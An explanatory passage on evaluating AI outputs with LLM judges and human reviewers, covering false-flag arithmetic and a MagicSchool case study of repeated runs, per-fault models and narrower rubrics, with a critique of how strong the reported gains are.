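Before routing outputs, an evaluator can collect verdicts from people and the judge on outputs with reliable reference labels, then compare their accuracy at each level of the judge's confidence, separately for each kind of task. Sending outputs to people makes sense only at the levels where people are more accurate, and the evaluator should confirm this on fresh outputs. Fifty outputs at one level would be too few to confirm an 11-point advantage like the one at DeepMind. The evaluator should still send people a random share of the outputs on which the judge is confident,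 as when estimating an average.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Many evaluators use a judge to search for rare failures and ask people to review only the outputs it flags. Even a fairly accurate judge can overwhelm these reviewers with false flags. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses contain a particular fault, and a judge finds all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. Reviewers will get about 110 flags, of which 9% are correct (the judge's precision). If 21 judges look for different faults and each wrongly flags 1% of sound responses independently, about 19% of sound responses will get at least one false flag.

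*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI products for schools handle millions of messages a month. The company uses 21 LLM judges, each of which looks for one fault, such as unsafe advice to a student or a reply that stops mid-sentence. Analysts review the flags to decide whether a product needs changing. Over six months, the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second LLM judge rejected 94% of those flags. One update to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the responses hadn't become worse.

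MagicSchool made three changes:

- **Repeated runs.** Most judges now run up to three, four or five times on the same response, and flag it only if every run fails it. The software stops at the first pass, which keeps the cost low.
- **A different model for each fault.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 was often better at judging tone and teaching quality, and GPT-5.4 at checking maths and structure.
- **Narrower rubrics.** Many now require a fault to be unambiguous or to affect most of the response. The old rubric for flattery, for example, could fail a reply for containing three phrases of praise, even if it also gave the student specific corrections.

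On 2,482 invented test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of real failures among them rose from 24 to 43. Precision therefore rose from 0.6% to 48.9%, so analysts would read about two flags for every real failure instead of about 167. The judge for shallow answers changed the most, from flagging 55% of the cases to flagging 0.12%.

The improvement is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Rohlfs and colleagues used the same test cases to tune the judges and to measure the result. They also checked the original 4,002 flags with fixed rules and some human review, but had people review all of the final 88. Of the 43 real failures, 30 were cut-off or malformed responses, some of which an ordinary program might have caught. The evidence that the judges became better at finding subtle problems with safety or teaching is therefore much weaker than the headline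 figure suggests.

Requiring every run to fail a response also makes the judge miss more real faults. If a judge catches a real fault 90% of the time and its runs are independent, five runs will all catch it only 59% of the time. Repeated runs of one model tend to repeat its misunderstandings, so they remove random false alarms better than consistent ones.

To check for missed failures, MagicSchool tested the judges on 570 severe cases that people had reviewed. The new versions caught all of them, while the old maths judge had caught 73% of its cases. But the company had deliberately made these failures unambiguous, and some judges had as few as 12 cases, so the test provides little evidence about moderate or borderline faults. MagicSchool keeps a separate, lower-priority record of responses that received different verdicts across runs. Analysts could review a random sample of those, and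 of the responses that passed, to find failures the stricter rule misses.
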